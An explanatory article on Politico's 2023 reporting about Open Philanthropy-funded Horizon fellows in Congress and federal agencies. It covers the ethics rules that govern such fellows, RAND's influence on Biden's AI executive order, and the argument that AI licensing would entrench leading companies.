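# Politico's 2023 reporting on Horizon fellows and the charge that AI licensing protects leading companies

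## What Politico reported about the Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a Washington nonprofit that trains people with knowledge of AI and biotechnology and pays them to work for a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Its first funding came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. On 13 October 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon described the fellows as part of a larger network that was pressing Washington to attend to the most extreme dangers of AI. Critics in the article objected that government licences for advanced AI, which several people in the network favoured, would protect the leading companies from competition. Open Philanthropy replied that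 such rules would burden only the largest developers.

Open Philanthropy's interest in AI policy comes from a concern with catastrophic risk, the possibility that future AI systems could kill vast numbers of people, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. The grantmaker is close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and part of that movement also prioritizes these risks. Licensing means that a developer must have the government's permission before it trains or releases certain AI models. One way to define which models need a license is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which a legal duty applies. The usual targets are frontier models, general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. By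 October 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had included licensing in a legislative framework.

Congress had few people on its own payroll who could judge such a proposal. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites Brookings Institution figures showing that House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, in which the charity evaluator Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, reports that fewer than 1% of people who finish a doctorate in AI go into government. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that on AI, Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing".

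Fellows on outside salaries had been filling some of the gap for decades before Horizon existed. For 2008 to 2018, POGO counted 230 Senate placements listed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. TechCongress, a newer programme, wrote in *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) that it expected to place 24 technologists in Congress that year. Horizon's first two cohorts had 15 and 20 people across all kinds of host, according to a Horizon announcement reproduced in the forum post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*. Horizon was therefore modest in size, but its patron and its focus on AI and biosecurity set it apart.

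### How the money reached the fellows

The fellowship is older than Horizon. Open Philanthropy advertised it under its own name in a 2021 call for applicants, with three tracks (executive branch, Congress, think tanks) and a stated interest in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology. According to its grant record, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort in January 2022, or roughly $191,000 a fellow. The sum covered grants to individual fellows, grants to some of their hosts, and the cost of running the programme. Some fellows were to receive their pay directly from Open Philanthropy as a scholarship grant, and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending on what the host required. The money for the first cohort therefore came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who financed Open Philanthropy, and each host got a full-time worker at little or no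 cost.

According to biographies that Open Philanthropy published, only two of the fifteen fellows went to Congress that first year, one with Senator Martin Heinrich and one with a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. Ten went to think tanks and three to the executive branch. Ten of the fifteen worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Their assignments were more varied than the phrase "AI advisers" suggests. One fellow joined a project on equity in civic technology, and another went to an emergency-response office in the health department.

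Horizon became involved later in 2022. Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, is a political scientist who had worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He then worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in an interview for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that he had no charity of his own at first, so Open Philanthropy incubated the project while he ran it independently. Open Philanthropy then gave Horizon launch grants. From that point Horizon selected the fellows, gave them about ten weeks of part-time training, helped them find a host and paid them. Most earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and recent graduates earned $70,000. Fellow and host had to choose each other, and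 the host directed the work. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists much the same terms for the next intake.

In 2023, neither Horizon nor its patron, Open Philanthropy, would say how much of Horizon's budget the patron still provided. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, told Bordelon that spending beyond the initial grant was "in flux", and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of current funding it made up. Later tax filings give a partial answer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a database built from those filings, shows that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave Horizon $11,837,990 in 2023. Horizon had spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent body. The Good Ventures grant makes up 39% of the $30.1 million in the database for 2022 to 2024, but the couple's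 share may have been much higher. More than half of the total came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which donors recommend gifts, and the filings name the charity but not the donor.

### The legal basis

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits such as Horizon to pay fellows in Congress as well as in federal agencies. A later Washington Examiner report, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, repeats the claim. It is broadly right about federal agencies but appears to be wrong about congressional offices.

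The Act allows temporary assignments between a "Federal agency" and certain outside bodies, including nonprofits that offer advice, research or education to governments. The U.S. Code defines federal agencies to include executive agencies, military departments, the courts, and legislative support bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It does not list the offices of senators or representatives, or the committees of either chamber. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal staff is not very similar to the listed support bodies, and the Act does not cover it without such an addition.

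Even in the agencies, the Act imposes conditions that Bordelon's sentence leaves out. According to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency must certify the outside organisation, both sides must sign a written agreement, an assignment lasts at most two years before any extension, and federal conflict-of-interest law applies to the person assigned. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. The outside organisation must also have employed the person in a career position for at least 90 days beforehand. That condition fits awkwardly with a fellowship whose salary begins the day the placement does, and Bordelon did not explain how Horizon's agency placements met it.

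In Congress, the authority comes from the chambers' ethics rules, which forbid private subsidy of official work but make an exception for fellowships. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, Senate Rule 38 allows a fellowship if the supervising senator judges that it is primarily for the fellow's educational benefit. The fellow may not work on issues related to the funder's interests, and if the fellow stays longer than four weeks, the senator must publicly report the source and amount of the pay. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* (2022) contains a similar exception and a similar bar on duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. In one of its examples, a drug company pays the salary of a scientist who spends a year with the Science Committee. The committee may accept this if she does not work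 on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

Outside pay for a fellow in Congress was lawful in principle, and common. The correction still matters because the congressional rules are looser where a reader of Bordelon's article would want them strict. POGO found that the House required no disclosure of who paid a fellow, and that about 14% of the Senate reports filed between 2016 and 2018 left the source of income blank. A Senate report also has to name only the organization that pays the fellow, so a form listing "Horizon" would have been complete without mentioning Open Philanthropy. There is a separate dispute over whether the ban on working for a funder's interests should have kept Horizon fellows away from AI bills.

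### What the offices confirmed

Bordelon counted "more than a dozen" AI fellows funded by Open Philanthropy across Congress, agencies and think tanks. Current and former fellows were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including CSET and the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation with long ties to the government. The information about these placements came mostly from Horizon's own website, and nobody in the article disputed it. The congressional placements drew the most attention because Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were the three senators the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on most for AI legislation. It is much less clear what each fellow did there, as the replies to Politico show.

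| Host | Fellow, as Bordelon reported | Reply to Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | AI fellow | Senior aides supervise the fellow; the senator decides policy |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (Republican) | AI fellow | None, after several requests |
| Sen. Todd Young (Republican) | Biosecurity fellow | "Limited involvement in AI policymaking"; mainly supports Young's seat on a biotechnology commission |
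| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI fellow who came straight from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |
| House Science Committee | AI fellow | Works on the committee's AI priorities under its policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI fellow, later a full-time employee | Worked largely on policy under the CHIPS and Science Act |

Bordelon concluded that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". The claim is hedged, and the evidence for it is thin. He cited an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" as part of the fellows' work. The phrase matches the 2021 call for applicants, which Open Philanthropy wrote before it had chosen any fellows. There it appears in a general description of what congressional fellows do, alongside preparing for hearings and building coalitions. Bordelon also cited photographs from a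 closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, which showed at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. Their attendance shows that they had access to a meeting with senators and technology executives, but not that they wrote a bill, and no office told Politico that a Horizon fellow had drafted one.

Blumenthal's office is the case most directly relevant to licensing. The senator was promoting a licensing plan and had a Horizon fellow working on AI. The fellow had come from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to license advanced AI. These facts are on record, and a reader may find it plausible that the fellow helped shape the plan, but the spokesperson refused to answer, so this is neither confirmed nor ruled out.

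Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found a Google document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy had written that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy promised "ideological diversity" and said that no particular worldview was required. By the time of the article, the wording was gone from Horizon's page about the fellowship.

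### Grants to think tanks and ties to companies

The fellowship cost little compared with Open Philanthropy's other spending in Washington. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, both to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. The Center for a New American Security received several grants, including one in 2020 specifically for the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing. Spokespeople for the think tanks disputed claims about the money's influence but not the grants themselves. CSET and RAND both said that funders had no say in their conclusions.

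Matheny has held positions at several of the organizations in this story. He was CSET's founding director, then oversaw technology policy in the Biden White House, then went to RAND. The Washington Examiner reported that he also once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In September 2023 he joined the five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. RAND's spokesperson called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

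The ties to the two AI companies were of different kinds, but the article opens by grouping them together, describing an organisation "tied to leading artificial intelligence firms". Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Levine said the grant was for safety work and bought no shares. The other financial link was a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, which Altman led in 2016. Asana and OpenAI also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo. Charity Navigator's data from Horizon's tax filing lists Helen Toner as Horizon's unpaid secretary until November 2023, and she sat on OpenAI's board until the same month.

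Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, so he stood to gain if the company prospered, though he told Politico that any returns would go back into philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board but, according to Levine, had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. These ties are close, but they are not evidence that either company paid for a fellow or chose where one went. The two companies also did not agree on licensing, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed in June.

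The best-documented push for licensing in the article came from RAND. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist there, emailed several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder, a detailed licensing proposal meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson confirmed the contents of the email and said that Alstott had wanted discretion because the draft was unfinished. Matheny recommended licensing openly, before the House Science Committee and in *The Washington Post*. Both men worked for RAND, which had large Open Philanthropy grants, and neither was a Horizon fellow. Bordelon named no Horizon fellow who had argued for licensing, in public or in private.

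## Whether the funding gave Open Philanthropy influence over policy

Open Philanthropy could have influenced policy by funding fellows even if none of them argued for licensing. It could have done so by choosing people who shared its concerns, by getting them into the offices that mattered most for AI, or through the drafting and advice they did there. Critics of the fellowship tended not to distinguish between these, although the evidence for each is quite different.

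### Who became a fellow

The best evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted like-minded fellows is the Google document of August 2022 that Bordelon quoted in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In it, Open Philanthropy welcomed candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said that it required no particular worldview, and Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, later denied that Horizon screened applicants for their beliefs. These statements are compatible with the welcome, because a programme can welcome people who care about a subject and still accept people who doubt its importance. But readers could see from the document what the funder cared about, so those who did not share the concern had less reason to apply. A fellowship can therefore fill up with like-minded people without rejecting anyone for their beliefs.

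It is unclear whether that happened. Bordelon gave no figures on what the fellows believed. In 2025 a person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows' views on effective altruism varied widely and that some were sceptical of it. The source was anonymous and probably friendly to Horizon, but the newspaper also noted that some fellows had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the effective altruists "so homogenous in their ideology", but she was describing the wider network that Open Philanthropy financed.

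It is much easier to show that the fellowship chose people by subject. All fifteen first fellows worked on AI or biosecurity, the two fields in which Open Philanthropy most feared a catastrophe. TechCongress, by contrast, looks for people with a general interest in technology policy, and its founder, Travis Moore, considers it a "red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that Congress would give AI one burst of attention and devote it to speculative dangers. On this view, the funder benefits when its preferred subject is better staffed than others, whatever the fellows think. This seems the most defensible form of the complaint about selection, though the fellows' work was broader than it implies. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that their projects included auditing AI tools for equity and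 studying technology infrastructure in Africa.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, wrote in November 2024 that his team spent almost no time advocating particular policies and that most of the money went to developing talent and to basic research (lukeprog, 2024, *lukeprog's Quick takes*, a series of forum posts). He added that grantees often disagreed with each other and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work, he wrote, including the premise that AI poses catastrophic risks at all. He also said that some grantees promoted rules that almost every frontier company opposed.

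A commenter named Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy worked with its critics, but guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of its grants. Muehlhauser conceded that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. Disagreement among grantees is evidence against a single party line. It is weaker evidence against a general tilt, because people can argue bitterly about remedies while agreeing that catastrophic risk deserves Congress's time.

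### Which offices took the fellows

The three senators who led Chuck Schumer's work on AI each had a Horizon fellow, which, more than anything else, made the fellowship look like a plan to influence policy. Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said that even while Zwetsloot's team worked for Open Philanthropy as consultants, the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement". Horizon does play some part in placement, offering fellows introductions, feedback on applications and interview preparation, according to its call for applicants on Binghamton University's website. That help could make some offices easier to reach than others, although most fellows receive several offers and choose among them.

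Offices writing AI bills have the most use for someone who understands AI, so fellows would probably gather there without anyone steering them. Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, for example, already had Horizon fellows when each took another AI fellow from a programme with different backers in October 2023. The party balance does not suggest a partisan scheme either. By the Washington Examiner's count in 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

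### Whether a fellow changed a bill

Successive drafts with a fellow's edits, emails proposing language that the office then adopted, or a senior aide's statement that the text came from the fellow would show that the fellow changed a bill. Tying the change to Open Philanthropy would take more, such as contact between the fellow and the funder about the bill, and some reason to think the office would not have written the same thing anyway. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner has published any such evidence about a Horizon fellow.

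The host offices said that the senator decides policy, and Richard Blumenthal's spokesperson added that Blumenthal puts consumers ahead of industry. These assurances do not settle whether the funding gave Open Philanthropy influence, because a senator can make every decision and still be choosing among options that a fellow prepared.

The closest thing to a test case is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, and legislators later added it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. During the fellowship, Banks's office had also drafted letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the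 bill and got no answer. Many effective altruists support restrictions on chip exports, but so do national security hawks, so Banks's office may have pursued the bill without the fellow's influence.

According to Horizon's own profiles, a fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee did work "supporting export controls". Another, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers such controls, studied whether they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government. Fellows therefore worked on measures that many people in their funder's movement wanted, but the profiles don't show that they changed any of those measures.

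Horizon's admirers have no better evidence of its effect on legislation. When Founders Pledge recommended the organisation to donors, it relied on the number and quality of placements, interviews with fellows and policy people, and the fact that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in public service or policy. The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, however, because Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and an office can decline to discuss a fellow's work, as Blumenthal's did.

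### Conflict of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at POGO, told Politico that fellows should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could conceivably gain. His objection does not depend on proof that a bill was changed, because someone with a reason to favour whoever pays them has a conflict of interest even if they don't act on it.

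Stretton's claim that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" is open to dispute as a description of Open Philanthropy, which had ties to two AI companies but was not one itself. Levine called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that in 2025 Moskovitz transferred the Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

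Levine's answer deals only with financial gain. The Senate's rule bars fellows from working on issues related to the funder's interests, and Open Philanthropy had an interest in AI policy, because it gave money in the hope that governments would take catastrophic risks seriously. Zwetsloot's answer addresses this part of the objection more directly. He said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes.

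How the rule applies then depends largely on who counts as the funder. If it is Horizon, which takes no policy positions, the rule forbids little. If it is Open Philanthropy, placing an AI fellow in an office that is writing AI law is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the rule. But that reading would probably also keep a medical society's fellow from working on health bills, which would defeat much of the purpose of hosting experts. Neither newspaper reported an ethics committee ruling on this question.

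David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about concealment. He thought paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the AI companies. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign policy experts for Hill offices through a supposedly independent foundation. The motive he suspected is unproven. Zwetsloot said he had always planned a separate organisation with several funders, and Open Philanthropy had published its first grant to Horizon.

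Skaggs's demand for "full disclosure" is nonetheless the stronger of the two objections, because it doesn't depend on judging anyone's motives and would be easy to meet. Horizon's later tax filings do not provide that disclosure. According to Grantable, Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable in 2024, both of which manage donor-advised funds.

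### Fellows paid for by AI companies

Two months after his first article, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* on a programme that fit Stretton's phrase about the AI industry much more literally. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices, including those of Heinrich and Rounds. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised that company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI, proposed the programme to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July 2023 and asked friends at the companies for donations. The fellows started in October.

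AAAS gave much the same defence as Horizon, saying that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellow went. This did not persuade Stretton either. He said most people would be concerned if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. He applied the same standard to both programmes, and Bordelon reported critically on both. The financial conflict was clearer at AAAS, because the companies behind its fellows had a direct commercial stake in AI legislation. Horizon depended more on a single funder with a settled view of what was most dangerous about AI, so it was more likely to favour one outlook.

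Levine and Zwetsloot had both cited AAAS and TechCongress as precedents for Horizon, but neither organisation was wholly separate from Horizon. Zwetsloot confirmed that Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help launch the new AI programme, and Impala, a database of charity grants, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress. Still, TechCongress showed that a stricter policy on corporate money was workable. It had started with funding from LinkedIn's co-founder, Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it had refused corporate donations for two years and was taking money from foundations such as Knight and Ford.

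### RAND and Biden's executive order

The best evidence that an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy changed federal policy concerns RAND. Section 4 of President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models, defined by a compute threshold, to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Shortly before the signing, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week".

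According to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Politico reported in December that RAND scientist Jeff Alstott, who had circulated a licensing proposal that spring, and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4 of the order. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony in September 2023. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. In Politico's article, as quoted by Liberty Nation, an AI researcher said RAND had become an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities.

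Drafts, a close match with earlier recommendations and an admission by RAND's head establish its influence fairly well. There is no such evidence for the fellows. The evidence about RAND does not show that Open Philanthropy requested any of what it did, and RAND denied that its grants affected its recommendations. Cruz oversimplified the funder's position by calling Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither company owned or financed it. The Washington Examiner described a more plausible mechanism in 2026. Donors often support people who already agree with them, which gives the donors' preferences more weight in policy debates, so Matheny and Alstott may well have needed no instructions.

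The same report describes a similar case in the White House. While serving there, Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and Buchanan later helped design limits on chip exports to China. Georgetown University paid his salary, but in this case the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan said that he complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

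On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency setting up a federal AI Safety Institute. They complained that NIST planned to fund outside AI safety research without open competition, and they cited a RAND report on biosecurity as an example of research that had not been through academic peer review. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, two people with knowledge of the plans said that RAND was an intended recipient. The committee would not confirm this, and NIST said that it had made no decision. Two months earlier, a Horizon fellow had been working on AI for the same committee. The committee's leaders would probably not have sent the letter if hosting a fellow gave Open Philanthropy control over them, though a fellow could still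 have real influence that falls far short of control.

### Horizon in 2026

Horizon kept growing after the publicity. In a job advertisement from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and a new cohort of 35, its largest yet. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows placed that year, all in Congress. Horizon's next intake will earn a base salary of $130,000, or at least $190,000 for a new grade of senior fellow. Horizon also runs a faster programme that sends experienced people into executive branch offices. It says more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, so any influence the fellowship has may come mostly after it ends. According to fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors, Horizon accepts no corporate or government money.

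Open Philanthropy, Horizon's original funder, was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It belongs to the effective altruism movement, which the government now openly attacks. In September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Under Secretary Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. These attacks make it hard to argue that the network "took over Washington", at least in the executive branch. Yet Horizon lists the department among its alumni's employers, so the hostility has not kept former fellows out of it.

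### Expertise on Congress's own payroll

Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Three years later, that still looks distant. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, October 2026) found that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting what looked like the first such person. Most offices depend on committee staff for technical knowledge, and the majority party hires most of those staff.

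Companies are ready to supply the knowledge of AI that Congress lacks. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* describes lobbyists for large AI companies offering draft bills to congressional offices. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The federation received $544,000 from Horizon, so it has its own interest in the matter.

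The usual proposal is to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports for Congress between 1972 and its closure in 1995. Congress could also pay for more committee staff or enlarge the technology team at its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. That team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute considers it "better than nothing" but no replacement for the old office. He broadly welcomes privately funded fellows, but notes that they usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a new assessment office would cost close to $100 million a year, while Horizon spent $5.2 million in 2024, according to Grantable.

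## How licensing could protect the leading companies

A licensing law could protect the leading AI companies whether or not anyone in Open Philanthropy's network helped write it. The degree of protection would depend on which models needed a licence and what a developer had to do to get one. The proposals of 2023 and 2024 differed on both points.

### What the proposals would have licensed

The best-known request for licensing came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which would have needed a licence itself. In May 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Under his proposal, the agency could also revoke licences. Altman added that new laws should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. Microsoft's president,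 Brad Smith, made a similar appeal soon afterwards.

At RAND, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny both favoured licensing, and the case for it there was based on danger, particularly from biological weapons. Alstott's plan borrowed the word "proliferation" from nuclear arms control. A scheme of this kind can control large clusters of AI chips, the training of models, and the distribution of finished models. Distribution matters because a model is a file, and no authority can recall it once someone has posted it online.

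Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a broader framework in September 2023. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have needed programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The framework set no compute threshold, so a small facial recognition company might have needed a licence too. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI training, both supported a tiered federal scheme along these lines.

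In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a complete model bill. It would have set up a federal agency to sort AI systems into tiers of concern, at first largely by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers would have needed permits for systems in the higher tiers.

### How a licence could favour incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often welcome strict regulation, including licensing, because it keeps newcomers out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" in this sense. The incumbent-protection argument applies Stigler's idea to AI, but critics have given several different reasons why a licence would keep newcomers out.

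Licensing could protect the leading companies partly because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a licence cost every developer $5 million a year in testing, security and legal work, that would be 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million, but 0.05% for one that takes in $10 billion. Deborah Raji made the general point in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, saying that only some companies would be in a position to cope with licensing, and that it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further".

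The comparison with revenue makes the burden look heavier than it would be at the frontier, where training is the main expense. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry doesn't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". If a newcomer can raise $1 billion for a single run, another $5 million adds only 0.5% to the cost. The cost argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that reaches smaller developers, as the Blumenthal-Hawley framework might have done, than against one limited to the largest models. Delay could still hurt a well-funded newcomer, which would be spending its investors' money while an agency considered its application.

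Incumbents could also gain from how officials choose the licensing criteria. An agency that has never licensed an AI model could base its standards on the safety policies and testing teams that the leading companies already have. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do. They would then avoid new compliance spending while their competitors had to catch up. Suresh Venkatasubramanian made the broader claim to Politico that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would put today's leading companies ahead.

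Developers of open-weight models could not meet some licence conditions, however much money they had. If the government withdrew OpenAI's licence for a model, OpenAI could shut off access to it, because the model runs on servers that the company controls. A developer that has published its weights can't do this, since other people already have copies, and it has no reliable way to monitor how they use them. A licence that required monitoring or withdrawal would therefore in effect forbid open release, even if the licence were free. Open release would still be possible under a licence that required only testing beforehand.

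In a statement for one of the Senate's AI forums, the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng wrote that some large companies would prefer not to compete with open-source software. He argued that they were therefore promoting fear of AI to obtain licensing or reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder". Supporters of licensing can accept most of what he says about the effect on open models and still disagree with him about the policy. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the fact that nobody can withdraw it after an open release is a reason to control its release.

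Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, were worried about political power as well as market power. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in June 2023, they described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture. If the lobbying succeeded, they wrote, AI companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. They also thought concentration would itself create risks, because a single security flaw in a dominant model would expose the thousands of applications built on it.

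Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that a government could enforce licensing for long. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. They argued that licensing would work for a few years at most before too many people could afford to train models of any given capability.

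These objections are in some tension, because a rule that nobody can enforce won't keep competitors out. They are compatible if legitimate companies obey the rule and malicious developers ignore it. Licensing would then weaken lawful competition without stopping the people it was mainly meant to stop. But that is a narrower objection than the claim that licensing is both useless and a powerful barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended their argument beyond licences. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) sets out the downsides of extraordinary measures against new technology in general.

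### Which critics blamed the funder

Relatively few critics of licensing connected it with Open Philanthropy or the Horizon fellows. Raji, who did, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licences and so lock in the position of OpenAI and Anthropic. Venkatasubramanian compared the network with the one that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had built in Washington, and called it "the same playbook". Senator Ted Cruz attacked Open Philanthropy by name in his 2024 letter to Matheny.

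The objection to licensing doesn't depend on what Politico reported about the fellows, because critics had raised it before the article appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote four months earlier and mentioned neither the fellows nor their funder. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had also argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and might undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment.

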